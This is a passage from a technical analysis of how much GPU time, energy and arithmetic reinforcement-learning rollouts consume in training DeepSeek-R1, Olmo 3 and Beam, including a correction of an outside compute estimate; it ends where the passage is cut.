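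The rollout share also depends on the number of tokens per step. Chang and colleagues' time per token implies that their DAPO run generated about 3.5 times as many tokens per step as their GRPO run. Generation took only 1.4 times as long, since larger batches use the hardware more efficiently, but the rest of the step took 3.4 times as long. Rollouts therefore took up 54% of step time with DAPO, compared with 74% with GRPO.

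Other work in the step also lowers rollouts' share of step time. In Chang and colleagues' tests, generation took about 32 seconds with both PPO and GRPO, but the rest of the step took 16 seconds with PPO, which also trains a critic, and 11 with GRPO. In Gao and colleagues' runs, computing rewards took 13% of the time for code and 5% for mathematics, which explains most of the difference between their rollout shares of 66% for code and 72% for mathematics. Inefficient updates also lower the share. Zhou and colleagues recorded update speeds from 0.8 to 341 tokens per GPU per second within one image-understanding task, partly because a fixed way of dividing the work among GPUs suited long sequences but not short ones.

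When in the run the measurements were taken may also matter. Gholipour and colleagues measured only the first 60 steps in their survey, whereas rollouts in He and colleagues' run kept getting longer for hundreds of steps. But the rollout lengths in the survey came from replayed requests, not from a model learning to reason, so measuring for longer might not have raised the rollout share.

Most of these researchers also present a faster way to generate rollouts. RhymeRL, from He and colleagues, for example, trains up to 2.6 times as fast as veRL. These researchers have a reason to choose workloads with long, uneven rollouts, where their method helps most, and less reason to tune the baseline, so their figures may overstate the typical share. Yang and colleagues have a different incentive. Their system runs generation and updates at the same time on the same GPUs and gains most when the two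 take similar amounts of time. Their shares at 16,000 tokens are indeed lower than those from He and colleagues. The survey, which presents no method of its own, reports the lowest shares for a 32-billion-parameter model, though its shorter answers alone could explain that.

### What 91% of the time implies about utilisation

A share of time does not give a share of arithmetic, but the two together show how inefficiently generation ran. Let *s* be the rollout share of GPU time, with *G* and *U* again the tokens generated and trained on. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the update's utilisation divided by generation's:

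$$u = \frac{3U}{G} \times \frac{s}{1-s}$$

If the trainer used every token once, generation accounted for a quarter of the FLOPs. With *s* at 91%, *u* is about 30, so generation ran at one-thirtieth of the update's utilisation. If the update ran at 30% utilisation, generation ran at about 1%. The same calculation gives a *u* of 16 for the code model and at least 57 for the runs with *s* above 95%.

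These ratios assume that the update filled all the time outside the rollout phase, but other phases share the remaining 9%. If rewards took 3 of those 9 percentage points, the update did the same arithmetic in less time, and the ratio rises to about 45. If the 9% instead included a reference pass, the hardware did more arithmetic in that time, and the ratio for the update and reference pass together is about 40.

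The token counts could change the result further. He and colleagues say their systems generate more rollouts than they need. If the trainer discarded half of the tokens, the ratio falls to 15, and if it used every token twice, the ratio rises to 61. One-thirtieth is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

It also combines slow decoding with waiting. If 46% of GPU time was idle, all of it during rollouts, the GPUs were decoding for only 45% of the time. While decoding, they ran at about one-fifteenth of their utilisation during the update, and waiting accounts for the remaining factor of two.

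Yang and colleagues' measurements can be used to check the method. In their H100 run with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, generation took 55% of the time, and the reference pass and update took 44%. Those two passes need four times as many FLOPs per token as generation, so the time split implies that their utilisation was 5 times that of generation. Hardware counters on an H100 machine showed that the matrix-multiplication units were active 10% of the time in generation and 56% in the reference pass and update, a ratio of 5.6. The close match supports the calculation and suggests that the thirtyfold gap is specific to He and colleagues' run rather than general to decoding.

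The counters also show that during generation, the H100's processors had work assigned 53% of the time but issued instructions in only 8% of cycles, because they were mostly waiting for memory. Ordinary GPU monitoring can miss this. The activity graphs in *History Rhymes* and *RollPacker* can show when a GPU is idle, but a GPU that looks busy may be doing very little arithmetic.

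## DeepSeek-R1: an outside estimate tested against the disclosed run

Developers rarely publish both the number of rollouts in a run and the GPU time it took, so outsiders have to work out one from the other. The result depends on the utilisation they assume. Such an estimate can be checked for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Ege Erdil published an estimate for Epoch AI that month, and DeepSeek disclosed the run's settings and GPU-hours in September. He calculated that reinforcement learning used about a fifth as many FLOPs as pretraining, but the disclosed settings imply less than 1%.

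### The pretraining run

R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s. Extending the context length took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and the original post-training took 5,000. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5.6 million, which excludes earlier research and test runs.

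At 6*N* FLOPs per token, pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, but this leaves out attention. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives about 250 billion FLOPs per token for 4,096-token sequences, compared with 222 billion for the weights alone. That raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24. Dividing by the GPU time gives 386 trillion FLOPs per second for each GPU, almost exactly the 385 trillion that the paper reports from training. The reported rate is 38.9% of the H800's 16-bit peak, which *Together with SGLang* (LMSYS, 2025) lists as 989 trillion.

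Erdil calculated a utilisation of only 23% for the same run. He left out attention and divided by the chip's 8-bit peak, because DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the training. He put that peak at 1,500 trillion operations per second because he assumed a slower version of the chip than the one DeepSeek had. Against the 16-bit peak, his figure becomes 35%. The utilisation figures below use the 16-bit peak unless they are Erdil's own.

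### Erdil's estimate

Erdil's formula multiplies the number of rollouts by their length, the model's active parameters and a fixed number of FLOPs. With *R* rollouts averaging *L* tokens, and *K* updates on each batch, it is

$$\text{FLOPs} = R \times L \times N \times [8 + 6(K-1)]$$

DeepSeek's first paper on R1 did not give all of these numbers, so Erdil took about 8,000 updates and an average rollout length of about 4,000 tokens from its graphs. He took the batch settings from *DeepSeekMath*, which he read as 1,024 questions per update with 64 rollouts each, and one update per batch (*K* = 1). These inputs give 524 million rollouts and 2.1 trillion tokens. At 37 billion active parameters and 8 FLOPs per parameter per token, this is about 6.1 × 10^23 FLOPs, just under a fifth of pretraining compute.

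He then considered whether low utilisation could make reinforcement learning as expensive as pretraining in GPU-hours. For that, utilisation would have to be five times lower than in pretraining, or around 5% on his scale, which he judged unrealistic. He gave two supporting arguments:

- **Time.** Generating 4,000 tokens in each of 8,000 rounds means 32 million tokens one after another. DeepSeek served R1 to customers at about 50 tokens per second per request, by his estimate, so this would take seven to eight days. The arithmetic would take about as long on DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs at the utilisation of pretraining.
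- **Price.** DeepSeek originally charged $1.10 per million output tokens for V3, so generating 2 trillion tokens should have cost at most $2.2 million. At the discounted price of $0.30, it would have cost $600,000.

He ultimately estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million in GPU time, and he thought this figure was as likely to be too high as too low.

### Why generation makes up half of the 8 FLOPs

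Erdil's total of 8 FLOPs equals the usual 2 for generation plus 6 for an update, but he split it into 4 for generation and 4 for the backward pass. He doubled the generation figure because DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, an unusual attention mechanism.

Attention consists of many parallel parts called heads. Each head compares the current token with "keys" computed from earlier tokens, then combines the corresponding "values". Most models cache these keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 instead caches one short compressed vector per token and layer, and can rebuild every head's keys and values from it. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3's cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B.

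The smaller cache requires more arithmetic. The attention heads work directly on the compressed vectors, because rebuilding every earlier key and value at each decoding step would be wasteful. Each compressed vector is longer than a single head's key or value, so each comparison takes more operations. Erdil estimates that attention takes as much arithmetic as the weights at a context of about 5,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. He treats the two as equal at 4,000 tokens, giving 2 FLOPs for the weights and 2 for attention.

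Updates avoid most of this extra work. Because the whole rollout is already available, the trainer can rebuild the keys and values once and use the ordinary form of attention, which takes less compute. In Zhao and colleagues' figures, attention adds only about 13% to training compute at 4,096 tokens. Attention therefore raises the rollout share of FLOPs in DeepSeek-V3, unlike in most models.

Erdil's count still overstates that share, for three reasons. First, a token in the middle of a 4,000-token rollout has only 2,000 tokens before it, so the average context is about half the rollout's length, or somewhat more when lengths vary, because long rollouts contain more of the tokens. Second, the count omits the update's forward pass. The trainer has to run the rollout through the model again because the generator does not keep the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Third, the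 count leaves out the reference model that DeepSeek's run also used.

The table corrects for all three, using Erdil's 5,000-token threshold for decoding and Zhao and colleagues' measurements for the other passes. It assumes all rollouts are the same length and ignores prompts, which average only 100 to 400 tokens in most of the question sets.

| Count, in FLOPs per active parameter and token | Generation | Update | Reference pass | Rollout share of FLOPs |
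|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 2 | 6 | 2 | 20% |
| Erdil | 4 | 4 | none | 50% |
| Corrected, 4,000-token rollouts | 2.8 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 24% |
| Corrected, 8,000-token rollouts | 3.6 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 27% |

The corrected totals are 12 to 14 FLOPs per parameter per token, so Erdil's figure of 8 was too low. If this had been his only error, his estimate would have been too small.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

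*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, both trained from the same base model on 512 H800 GPUs. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, which took about 198 hours. It then trained R1 in about 80 hours, over several stages that started with examples derived partly from R1-Zero's output.

R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, R1 took 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours would cost $294,000 at $2 per hour. That total excludes preparatory experiments on A100s with a smaller model. CTV News understated the run by reporting 80 hours of training on 512 chips, which omits R1-Zero. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model.

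The GPU time alone shows that Erdil's estimate of 6.1 × 10^23 FLOPs was too high. Running at their 16-bit peak for 198 hours, 512 H800s could do 3.6 × 10^23 FLOPs. The 8-bit peak is twice as high, but the GPUs would still have had to average 84% of it to reach his estimate. At the speed DeepSeek achieved in pretraining, they would have done 1.4 × 10^23 FLOPs.

Guo and colleagues also report that each update used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts, and that R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 updates. The generator produced 8,192 rollouts at a time, and the trainer split them into 16 batches and used each batch for one update. The run therefore had 650 rounds of generation and 5.3 million rollouts.

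According to the paper, DeepSeek limited each rollout to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and 65,536 after that. Even if every rollout had reached its limit, the run would have generated 0.21 trillion tokens, a tenth of Erdil's figure.

The average length is less certain. Erdil's figure of 4,000 tokens covers only about the first 8,000 updates, and Guo and colleagues report that rollouts became much longer when the limit doubled. An average of 8,000 over the whole run is probably too high, because if the first 8,200 updates averaged 4,000 tokens, the last 2,200 would have to average about 23,000. Samples from a later stage of R1's training averaged between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens (6,094 for mathematics and 7,436 for code), but DeepSeek had kept only the correct ones.

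| | Erdil's estimate | Disclosed R1-Zero run |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per update | 1,024 | 32 |
| Rollouts per question | 64 | 16 |
| Total rollouts | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Average rollout length (tokens) | 4,000 | 4,000–8,000 (assumed) |
| Tokens generated | 2.1 trillion | 21–43 billion |
| FLOPs | 6.1 × 10^23 | 0.9–2.1 × 10^22 |
| GPU-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |
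| Utilisation (16-bit peak) | 35% | 2.6–5.9% |

The FLOPs and utilisation in the last column are calculated from the disclosed settings with the corrected counts above.

The paper's figures for the number of training questions do not match. At 32 questions per update, R1-Zero's 10,400 updates use 333,000 questions, which the paper describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a set of 208,000 questions, but the paper lists only about 80,000 for reasoning. R1-Zero may have used a larger set than the one listed. If it instead made 1.6 passes through 80,000 questions, it generated only 2 million rollouts, and both the FLOPs and the utilisation were even lower.

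### The wrong input was the batch size

Erdil assumed 65,536 rollouts per update, 128 times the real number. He slightly underestimated the number of updates, so his total number of rollouts was about 98 times the real total. He had called the batch size his biggest source of uncertainty, but the only alternative he mentioned was 512 questions, which would have halved the result.

The mistake may come from an ambiguous phrase in *DeepSeekMath*, which says that the model generated 64 outputs per question and that "the training batch size is 1024". Erdil took this to mean 1,024 questions, but it could also mean 1,024 rollouts from 16 questions. Guo and colleagues use the phrase in the second sense, since their "training batch size of 512" is 32 questions times 16 rollouts. With 1,024 rollouts per update and his other inputs unchanged, Erdil's formula gives 9.7 × 10^21 FLOPs, within the range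 calculated from the disclosed settings.

His estimate of GPU-hours was much closer, at about five times the real figure for R1-Zero. He overestimated the FLOPs by a factor of roughly 30 to 65, but he also overestimated utilisation by a factor of 6 to 13, and the two errors partly cancelled out.

### Was such low utilisation realistic?

The 5% utilisation that Erdil considered unrealistic corresponds to about 7% of the 16-bit peak, or 70 trillion FLOPs per second for each GPU. R1-Zero's run would have averaged about 25 trillion if its rollouts averaged 4,000 tokens, and 59 trillion if they averaged 8,000. Utilisation was therefore probably below that 5%, since reaching it would have required rollouts to average about 9,000 tokens over the whole run.

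His argument from prices fails for the same reason. At $1.10 per million tokens, 21 to 43 billion tokens would cost $23,000 to $47,000, but R1-Zero's GPU time cost $202,000. Updates can't explain most of the difference. If they and the reference passes ran at the speed of pretraining, they took only 5% to 11% of the GPU-hours, and generation, waiting and moving models in and out of memory took the rest.

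A commercial service can process tokens cheaply because it combines requests from many users. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives DeepSeek's serving speed as 14,800 output tokens per second for each server of eight H800s. R1-Zero's run generated an average of only 470 to 930 tokens per second per server over its 198 hours. Even if generation took only half of that time, its speed was at most about an eighth of the serving speed.

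The run had too few rollouts to keep the GPUs busy. A round of 8,192 rollouts gives each of the 512 GPUs 16. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, so by the earlier rule of thumb, one copy of the model needs to process about 5,400 sequences at once before arithmetic on the weights becomes the limit. One round had enough rollouts for a single copy spread over all the GPUs, but not for several copies on fewer GPUs each, and the number of unfinished rollouts fell as the round went on.

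Long rollouts also set a minimum time for each round. The 650 rounds averaged 18 minutes each, including the updates. At Erdil's 50 tokens per second, a rollout of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, and one of 65,536 takes 22. If every round contained one rollout at the token limit, generation would have taken 143 hours at that speed, or 72% of the run's wall-clock time. DeepSeek has not published the actual share of time spent on generation.

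This may be why the run could not use the large batches of a commercial service, which slow each rollout. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's service averaged only 20 to 22 tokens per second. At that speed, a 32,768-token rollout takes about 26 minutes, longer than the average round. If every round included one rollout of that length, generation would have needed at least 36 tokens per second to finish within 198 hours, even if the updates took no time.

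DeepSeek also used speculative decoding, in which a small extra module proposes a further token and the main model checks it. Zhao and colleagues report that this makes generation 1.8 times as fast in DeepSeek's service. Guo and colleagues say it helped the longest rollouts finish sooner. The FLOP counts above leave out the extra arithmetic for rejected tokens.

Erdil's estimate of seven to eight days was close to the actual time of just over eight. But he used the average rollout length when he should have used the longest, and he assumed 8,000 rounds of generation instead of 650. These errors almost cancelled out, because he calculated 32 million consecutive tokens and the run's total would be 26 million if one rollout reached the length limit in every round.

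### Two comparisons with pretraining

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.8% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, but about 0.25% to 0.6% as many FLOPs. Both runs used H800s, so the gap between these percentages comes from utilisation, which was 7 to 15 times higher in pretraining.

Published comparisons often report a ratio of GPU-hours as a ratio of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts R1-Zero at 3.75% of "pre-training compute", which is 100,000 GPU-hours divided by 2.664 million. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives about 5% for R1, based on 147,000 and 2.8 million GPU-hours. Both figures are reasonable for comparing cost, but they greatly overstate how much arithmetic the reinforcement learning used relative to pretraining.

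The 41,000 GPU-hours for R1 itself are harder to convert into FLOPs because Guo and colleagues do not report the number of updates in its first reinforcement-learning stage. The second stage had 1,700 updates. If R1's training had the same utilisation as R1-Zero's, the two together took 0.35% to 0.8% of the FLOPs used in pretraining and 5.3% of the GPU-hours.

That small amount of compute raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

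R1's supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from finished examples, shows how much less GPU time the same amount of arithmetic can take without generation. DeepSeek trained the base model for two to three passes on about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens. At 250 billion FLOPs per token, this takes 2.2 to 3.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, between a tenth and a third of R1-Zero's total. At pretraining speed, it would take only 1,600 to 2,300 GPU-hours, about 2% of R1-Zero's GPU-hours.

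## Olmo 3: GPUs, energy and arithmetic from one open run

DeepSeek disclosed how long R1-Zero's GPUs ran, but not how that time was split between generation and updates. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit, has published this split for Olmo 3, its family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. A later study reports the GPU-hours, electricity and tokens for each training stage. During reinforcement learning for the larger reasoning model, rollouts took 71% of the GPU-hours and about 88% of the energy, but only 25% of the FLOPs if the trainer used every token.

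### Twenty servers generating, eight training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an asynchronous system that trains the Olmo 3 Think reasoning models with a variant of GRPO. The tasks cover mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. Each update of the 32-billion-parameter model uses eight rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens each for each of 128 questions. The variant drops the drift penalty, so the system doesn't need to run a reference model.

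Reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter model used 20 servers to generate rollouts and 8 to train, with eight H100s per server, so generation took 71% of the GPU-hours. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 7 servers generated rollouts and 2 trained, so generation took 78%.

The larger model's trainer spent 75% of its time waiting for rollouts. Ettinger and colleagues spread the model over as few GPUs as memory allowed and did not try to speed up the updates, since faster updates would only have meant more waiting.

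The Olmo 3 paper also estimates that, excluding the time the trainer spent waiting, generation used about 5 times as much compute as training for the larger model and 14 times as much for the smaller. Compute here means GPU time in use, not FLOPs. To get the ratio, the number of generating servers should be divided by the product of the number of training servers and the fraction of time the trainer was busy. For the smaller model, 7/(2 × 0.25) gives 14, which matches the paper. For the larger one, 20/(8 × 0.25) gives 10, twice the paper's figure.

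A ratio of 5 would be right if the larger model's trainer had been busy half the time. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that they divided this model among its training GPUs inefficiently, which would slow updates and keep the trainer busier, but this conflicts with their report that the trainer spent 75% of its time waiting. In one main run, which they call broadly representative, the update took only 125 of a step's 1,000 seconds. A trainer busy for an eighth of the time would raise the ratios to 20 and 28. The ratio of 5 remains unexplained, and 10 fits the published set-up better.

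### Keeping the generator full

Ettinger and colleagues sped up generation mainly by reducing the time GPUs spend on partly empty batches. With static batching, as in the synchronous runs above, a place in the batch stays empty once its rollout ends. Continuous batching puts a new question into each place as soon as it is free.

If every batch contains a rollout that runs to the limit, the fraction of places that static batching leaves empty is

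$$\frac{\text{maximum length} - \text{average length}}{\text{maximum length}}$$

Responses average 14,628 tokens, with a maximum of about 32,000, so at most 54% of the batch's places go unused. The share is lower when batches finish sooner. Filling all the unused places would make generation at most 2.2 times as fast.

The measured gain from continuous batching alone was much smaller. Ettinger and colleagues ran two-hour tests on two servers with eight A100s each, one generating and one training, and added their improvements one at a time. The figures cover only the generating server.

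| Generation software | Tokens per second | Gain over previous row | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system (Olmo 2) | 881 | – | 0.30% |
| Plus continuous batching | 975 | 11% | 0.33% |
| Plus better threading | 1,358 | 39% | 0.46% |
| Plus in-flight weight updates | 2,949 | 117% | 1.01% |

Continuous batching probably gained so little because the places it kept full still had to empty before every weight update. Each copy of the model finished its current rollouts, discarded its attention cache and loaded the new weights. The first version was slower than static batching until the engineers added a separate process to keep the queue of questions filled.

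In-flight weight updates remove this interruption. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, introduced the technique, which works as follows:

1. The trainer finishes an update and signals that new weights are ready.
2. The generator pauses briefly, in the middle of its rollouts, and receives them over a fast network.
3. It continues the same rollouts with the new weights, keeping the attention cache that the old weights produced.

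A long rollout can therefore contain tokens from many successive versions of the model, starting with the oldest. The cache is also slightly out of date. Recomputing it after every update would fix that but require extra prefill, and Piché and colleagues found little need to do so. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, token probabilities computed with the old cache were only slightly further from the newest model's than those computed with a fresh cache.

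They also calculated the speedup from in-flight updates, assuming 128 H100s and rollout lengths spread evenly from one token to the maximum. A conventional system uses all 128 GPUs to generate rollouts, in batches that shrink as rollouts finish, and then uses all 128 to train. With in-flight updates, 44 GPUs each keep 192 rollouts in progress and together generate 92% as fast as the 128 did, which leaves 84 GPUs free to train at the same time. Overall, the system processes 1.57 times as many tokens in the same time.

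In their actual training runs on mathematics problems, the model reached the same reward in about half the time taken by a simulated conventional system that generated enough rollouts for 32 updates at once. Generating that many keeps the GPUs fuller, but the later updates learn from rollouts by an outdated model, and training diverged when they tried 64. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* also reports that in-flight updates consistently beat alternating phases. They sped up learning and raised the level at which performance eventually flattened out, which the paper attributes to fresher rollouts.

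Ettinger and colleagues credit in-flight updates with making their training up to four times as fast, but their table gives a factor of 2.2 for that step and 3.3 for all three improvements together. Ai2's announcement of the models, *Olmo 3* (2025), attributes the fourfold gain to all three combined, which better fits both the table and the time taken by full runs. One pass through the 7-billion-parameter model's training questions took 14 days on nine servers with the old system and 7 days on five with the new one, a 3.6-fold reduction in GPU-hours.

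After these improvements, the generator in the test used 43% of its memory bandwidth but only 1% of its arithmetic capacity. Keeping batches full removes the waiting, but memory bandwidth still limits decoding.

### Energy as a measure of rollout share

Electricity use is a fourth measure of rollout share, alongside FLOPs, GPU-hours and wall-clock time. An idle GPU draws less power than a busy one, so measuring energy gives idle hours less weight than counting GPU-hours does. Energy use isn't proportional to FLOPs either, because moving data from memory also takes power.

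Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, calculated the energy used in every stage of Olmo 3's training. They sampled each GPU's power draw more than once a second, then multiplied the result by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment and by 1.2 for data-centre overheads such as cooling.

For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, generation took 88% of the reinforcement-learning energy. It took 87% of the energy for all the post-training specific to that model, which also includes a short stage of training on preferred and rejected answers. Generation's share of energy is higher than its 71% share of GPU-hours because each generating GPU drew about 600 watts, compared with 130 to 220 watts for training GPUs across Olmo 3 runs. The training GPUs' average in this run works out at 212 watts.

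The 600 watts appears to be one general estimate applied to every run, because all four of the study's energy figures for generation equal the GPU-hours multiplied by 600 watts and the two overhead factors, to within rounding. The result does not depend heavily on this estimate. If the generating GPUs drew only 400 watts, generation would still account for 82% of the energy.

The overhead factors may also inflate generation's share. They scale with GPU power, which implies that the rest of a server uses only a third as much electricity when its GPUs are waiting. If the rest of the server drew the same power in both groups of servers, generation's share would be about 80%.

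In reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, the generator and the trainer each used 2,853 GPU-hours. The generator used 4.7 times as much energy because its GPUs drew more power on average, so rollouts took half of the GPU-hours and 82% of the energy.

The energy figures for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model are less reliable. Morrison and colleagues list 4,880 GPU-hours each for the generator and the trainer, but Ettinger and colleagues used 56 GPUs for generation and 16 for training. If the trainer's figure is right, the run lasted 12.7 days, fairly close to the roughly 15 days that Ettinger and colleagues report, and the generator used about 17,100 GPU-hours. Generation would then account for 91% of the energy, compared with 73% based on the listed hours.

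Longer rollouts also make the whole stage use more energy. Reasoning rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the trainer for the larger reasoning model processed 33 times as many tokens as the trainer for its Instruct counterpart. Post-training the reasoning model took 17 times as much energy in total as post-training the Instruct model.

### Half a percent of the FLOPs, nine percent of the GPU-hours

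Morrison and colleagues put the number of tokens processed by the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's trainer at 18.7 billion. In pretraining, according to Ettinger and colleagues, the model processed 5.5 trillion. (The energy study labels this stage "6T", roughly the size of the full dataset, but the larger model's pretraining stopped early.)

Pretraining took about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOPs, at 6*N* FLOPs per token. Reinforcement learning took 8*N* FLOPs per token, or 4.8 × 10^21 FLOPs in total, if the generator produced only the tokens that the trainer used.

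| 32-billion-parameter reasoning model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 1.06 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^21 | 0.45% |
| Energy (megawatt-hours) | 1,423 | 98 | 6.9% |
| GPU-hours | 1,050,000 | 95,900 | 9.1% |
| Average utilisation | 28% | 1.4% | 5% |

These FLOP counts omit attention, which would raise the ratio of FLOPs by less than a tenth. The effect is small because attention reaches back only 4,096 tokens in three quarters of the model's layers, so long rollouts need much less extra arithmetic than they would with full attention in every layer. The counts also omit a second 32-billion-parameter model that judges the chat answers. Chat makes up about a fifth of the training questions, so if the judge processed those rollouts in full, it would add about 5% to the reinforcement-learning total.

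The ratio of reinforcement-learning to pretraining GPU-hours is about 20 times the ratio of FLOPs, because the GPUs did arithmetic 20 times as fast in pretraining. Pretraining ran at 41% utilisation at full speed and averaged about 28% over all recorded GPU-hours, counting only arithmetic with the weights. Crashes and restarts explain some of the difference. In reinforcement learning, the generator averaged about 0.5% utilisation and the trainer 3.7%.

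The arithmetic for reinforcement learning would have taken about 4,800 GPU-hours at pretraining's average speed. The run used about 91,000 GPU-hours more than that. Generation accounted for about three quarters of the extra hours and the trainer for the rest, most of which it spent waiting.

It isn't clear which part of the training the energy study covers. Its 95,900 GPU-hours correspond to 17.8 days on 224 GPUs, but Ettinger and colleagues report about 5 days of reinforcement learning for the first version of the model. Ai2 then continued the run for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. Ettinger and colleagues' table of settings lists 750 updates, which would require an implausible average of 24,000 tokens per rollout to reach 18.7 billion tokens.

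The study's token and GPU-hour figures are consistent with each other, though. At 1,000 seconds per step, 17.8 days allows about 1,540 updates, so 18.7 billion tokens comes to 11,900 per rollout. The twentyfold gap should therefore hold even if the figures cover only part of the run. The finished Olmo 3.1 model received more reinforcement learning than the table shows. The 21-day extension alone took 112,900 GPU-hours, or 10.7% of the pretraining figure.

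### Rollouts that never reached the trainer

The generator must have produced more than 18.7 billion tokens, because the system discards all eight rollouts for a question whenever they receive the same reward, then draws more until it has a full batch. Ettinger and colleagues call this active sampling and contrast it with the older method in DAPO, which generated rollouts for three times as many questions as each batch needed.

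Discarded tokens add to the FLOPs of generation but not to its GPU-hours, which already include the time spent on them. The more tokens the run discarded, the further the generator's utilisation must have exceeded the 0.5% calculated above, which limits how many it can plausibly have discarded.

| Tokens generated per token trained on | Generator's utilisation | Rollout share of FLOPs | Reinforcement-learning FLOPs relative to pretraining |
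|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing discarded) | 0.5% | 25% | 0.45% |
| 2 | 1% | 40% | 0.57% |
| 3 (as in DAPO) | 1.5% | 50% | 0.68% |
| 20 | 10% | 87% | 2.6% |
| 78 | 38% | 96% | 9.1% |

The second row matches the utilisation in Ettinger and colleagues' benchmark, although that ran on A100s. The fourth uses the 10% utilisation that Piché and colleagues treat as typical for generation, which would mean that the system discarded 95% of its tokens. Even then, reinforcement learning would have taken less than 3% as many FLOPs as pretraining. The FLOP ratio would reach the 9% found for GPU-hours only if the generator decoded at nearly the utilisation that pretraining reached at full speed.

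Before the runs started, Ettinger and colleagues filtered out questions that were too easy by generating eight rollouts per question with the 7-billion-parameter model as it was before reinforcement learning. The final set has 104,869 questions, so if they tested all of them, the filtering took at least 839,000 rollouts, compared with 717,000 in that model's training run. If both kinds of rollout were equally long, including the filtering raises the rollout share of FLOPs for the smaller model from 25% to 42%. The larger model reused the filtered questions.

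Experiments add far more GPU time than filtering or discarded rollouts. Morrison and colleagues found that trial runs, failed runs and tests of different settings used more than 90% of the GPU-hours for reinforcement learning across the Olmo 3 family, compared with 68.5% for pretraining. In the final runs for all the models, reinforcement learning took 9% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. With experiments included, it took 35% as many (1.41 million compared with 4.07 million). Generating rollouts accounted for 64% of the 1.41 million.

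## Beam: an agentic run that used more GPU time than pretraining

Beam's reinforcement learning took more than twice as many GPU-hours as its pretraining, whereas for R1-Zero and the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model it took less than a tenth as many. Beam is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from Reflection AI with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. Reflection trained it to work as an agent that edits code, runs commands and uses other tools over many turns. About four fifths of the reinforcement-learning GPUs generated rollouts. The reinforcement-learning run probably used fewer FLOPs than pretraining, but outsiders can only estimate the number because Reflection does not give the average rollout length.

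### More than twice the GPU time of pretraining

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the size and duration of both stages. Both used GB300s, a newer NVIDIA GPU than the H100, so their GPU time is directly comparable.

| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 6,144 | about 10,500 |
| Duration | 21.9 days | about 28 days |
| GPU-days | 135,000 | 294,000 |
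| Output or data | 23.8 trillion tokens | over 100 million rollouts |

The ratio of RL to pretraining GPU-days is 2.2, which is probably somewhat too high because it assumes that the run used its peak of about 10,500 GPUs throughout. At that peak, 1,920 GPUs were training and 8,576 were generating. Reflection changed the size of the trainer several times, and the ratio of generating to training GPUs varied from 3.9:1 to 5.4:1. An average of 4,800 GPUs, less than half the peak, would still have matched pretraining's GPU time.

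It is also unclear whether the four weeks cover all the work that produced the 100 million rollouts. One passage of the report attributes all of them to the four-week campaign. Another counts just over 80 million for the twelve production jobs, and reaches 100 million only by adding test runs and a later stage that merged two separately trained versions of the model. The pretraining figure also leaves out midtraining, an intermediate stage that lasted about 94 hours. If midtraining also used 6,144 GPUs, counting it as pretraining would lower the ratio to about 1.9.

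Both totals include idle time. Pretraining's 21.9 days include crashes, restarts and 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. The reinforcement-learning total includes time GPUs spent waiting for data or recovering from 99 recorded failures. When a generating machine failed, its unfinished rollouts had to start again from the prompt.

Reflection assigned 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack to the main job and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less urgent work. The GPU counts of 6,144 and 10,496 are both multiples of 64, which suggests that neither includes the spares. The reinforcement learning total also appears to exclude the GPUs used by the judge models that reviewed some rollouts, because those models ran as a separate service and the trainer and generator already account for all 10,496 GPUs.

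### Generation, training and tools on separate machines

Half of Beam's rollouts finished within about 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour. About one update in five used at least one rollout that had taken more than six hours. In a synchronous system, thousands of GPUs would have spent much of that time waiting. Beam's training was fully asynchronous and worked like this:

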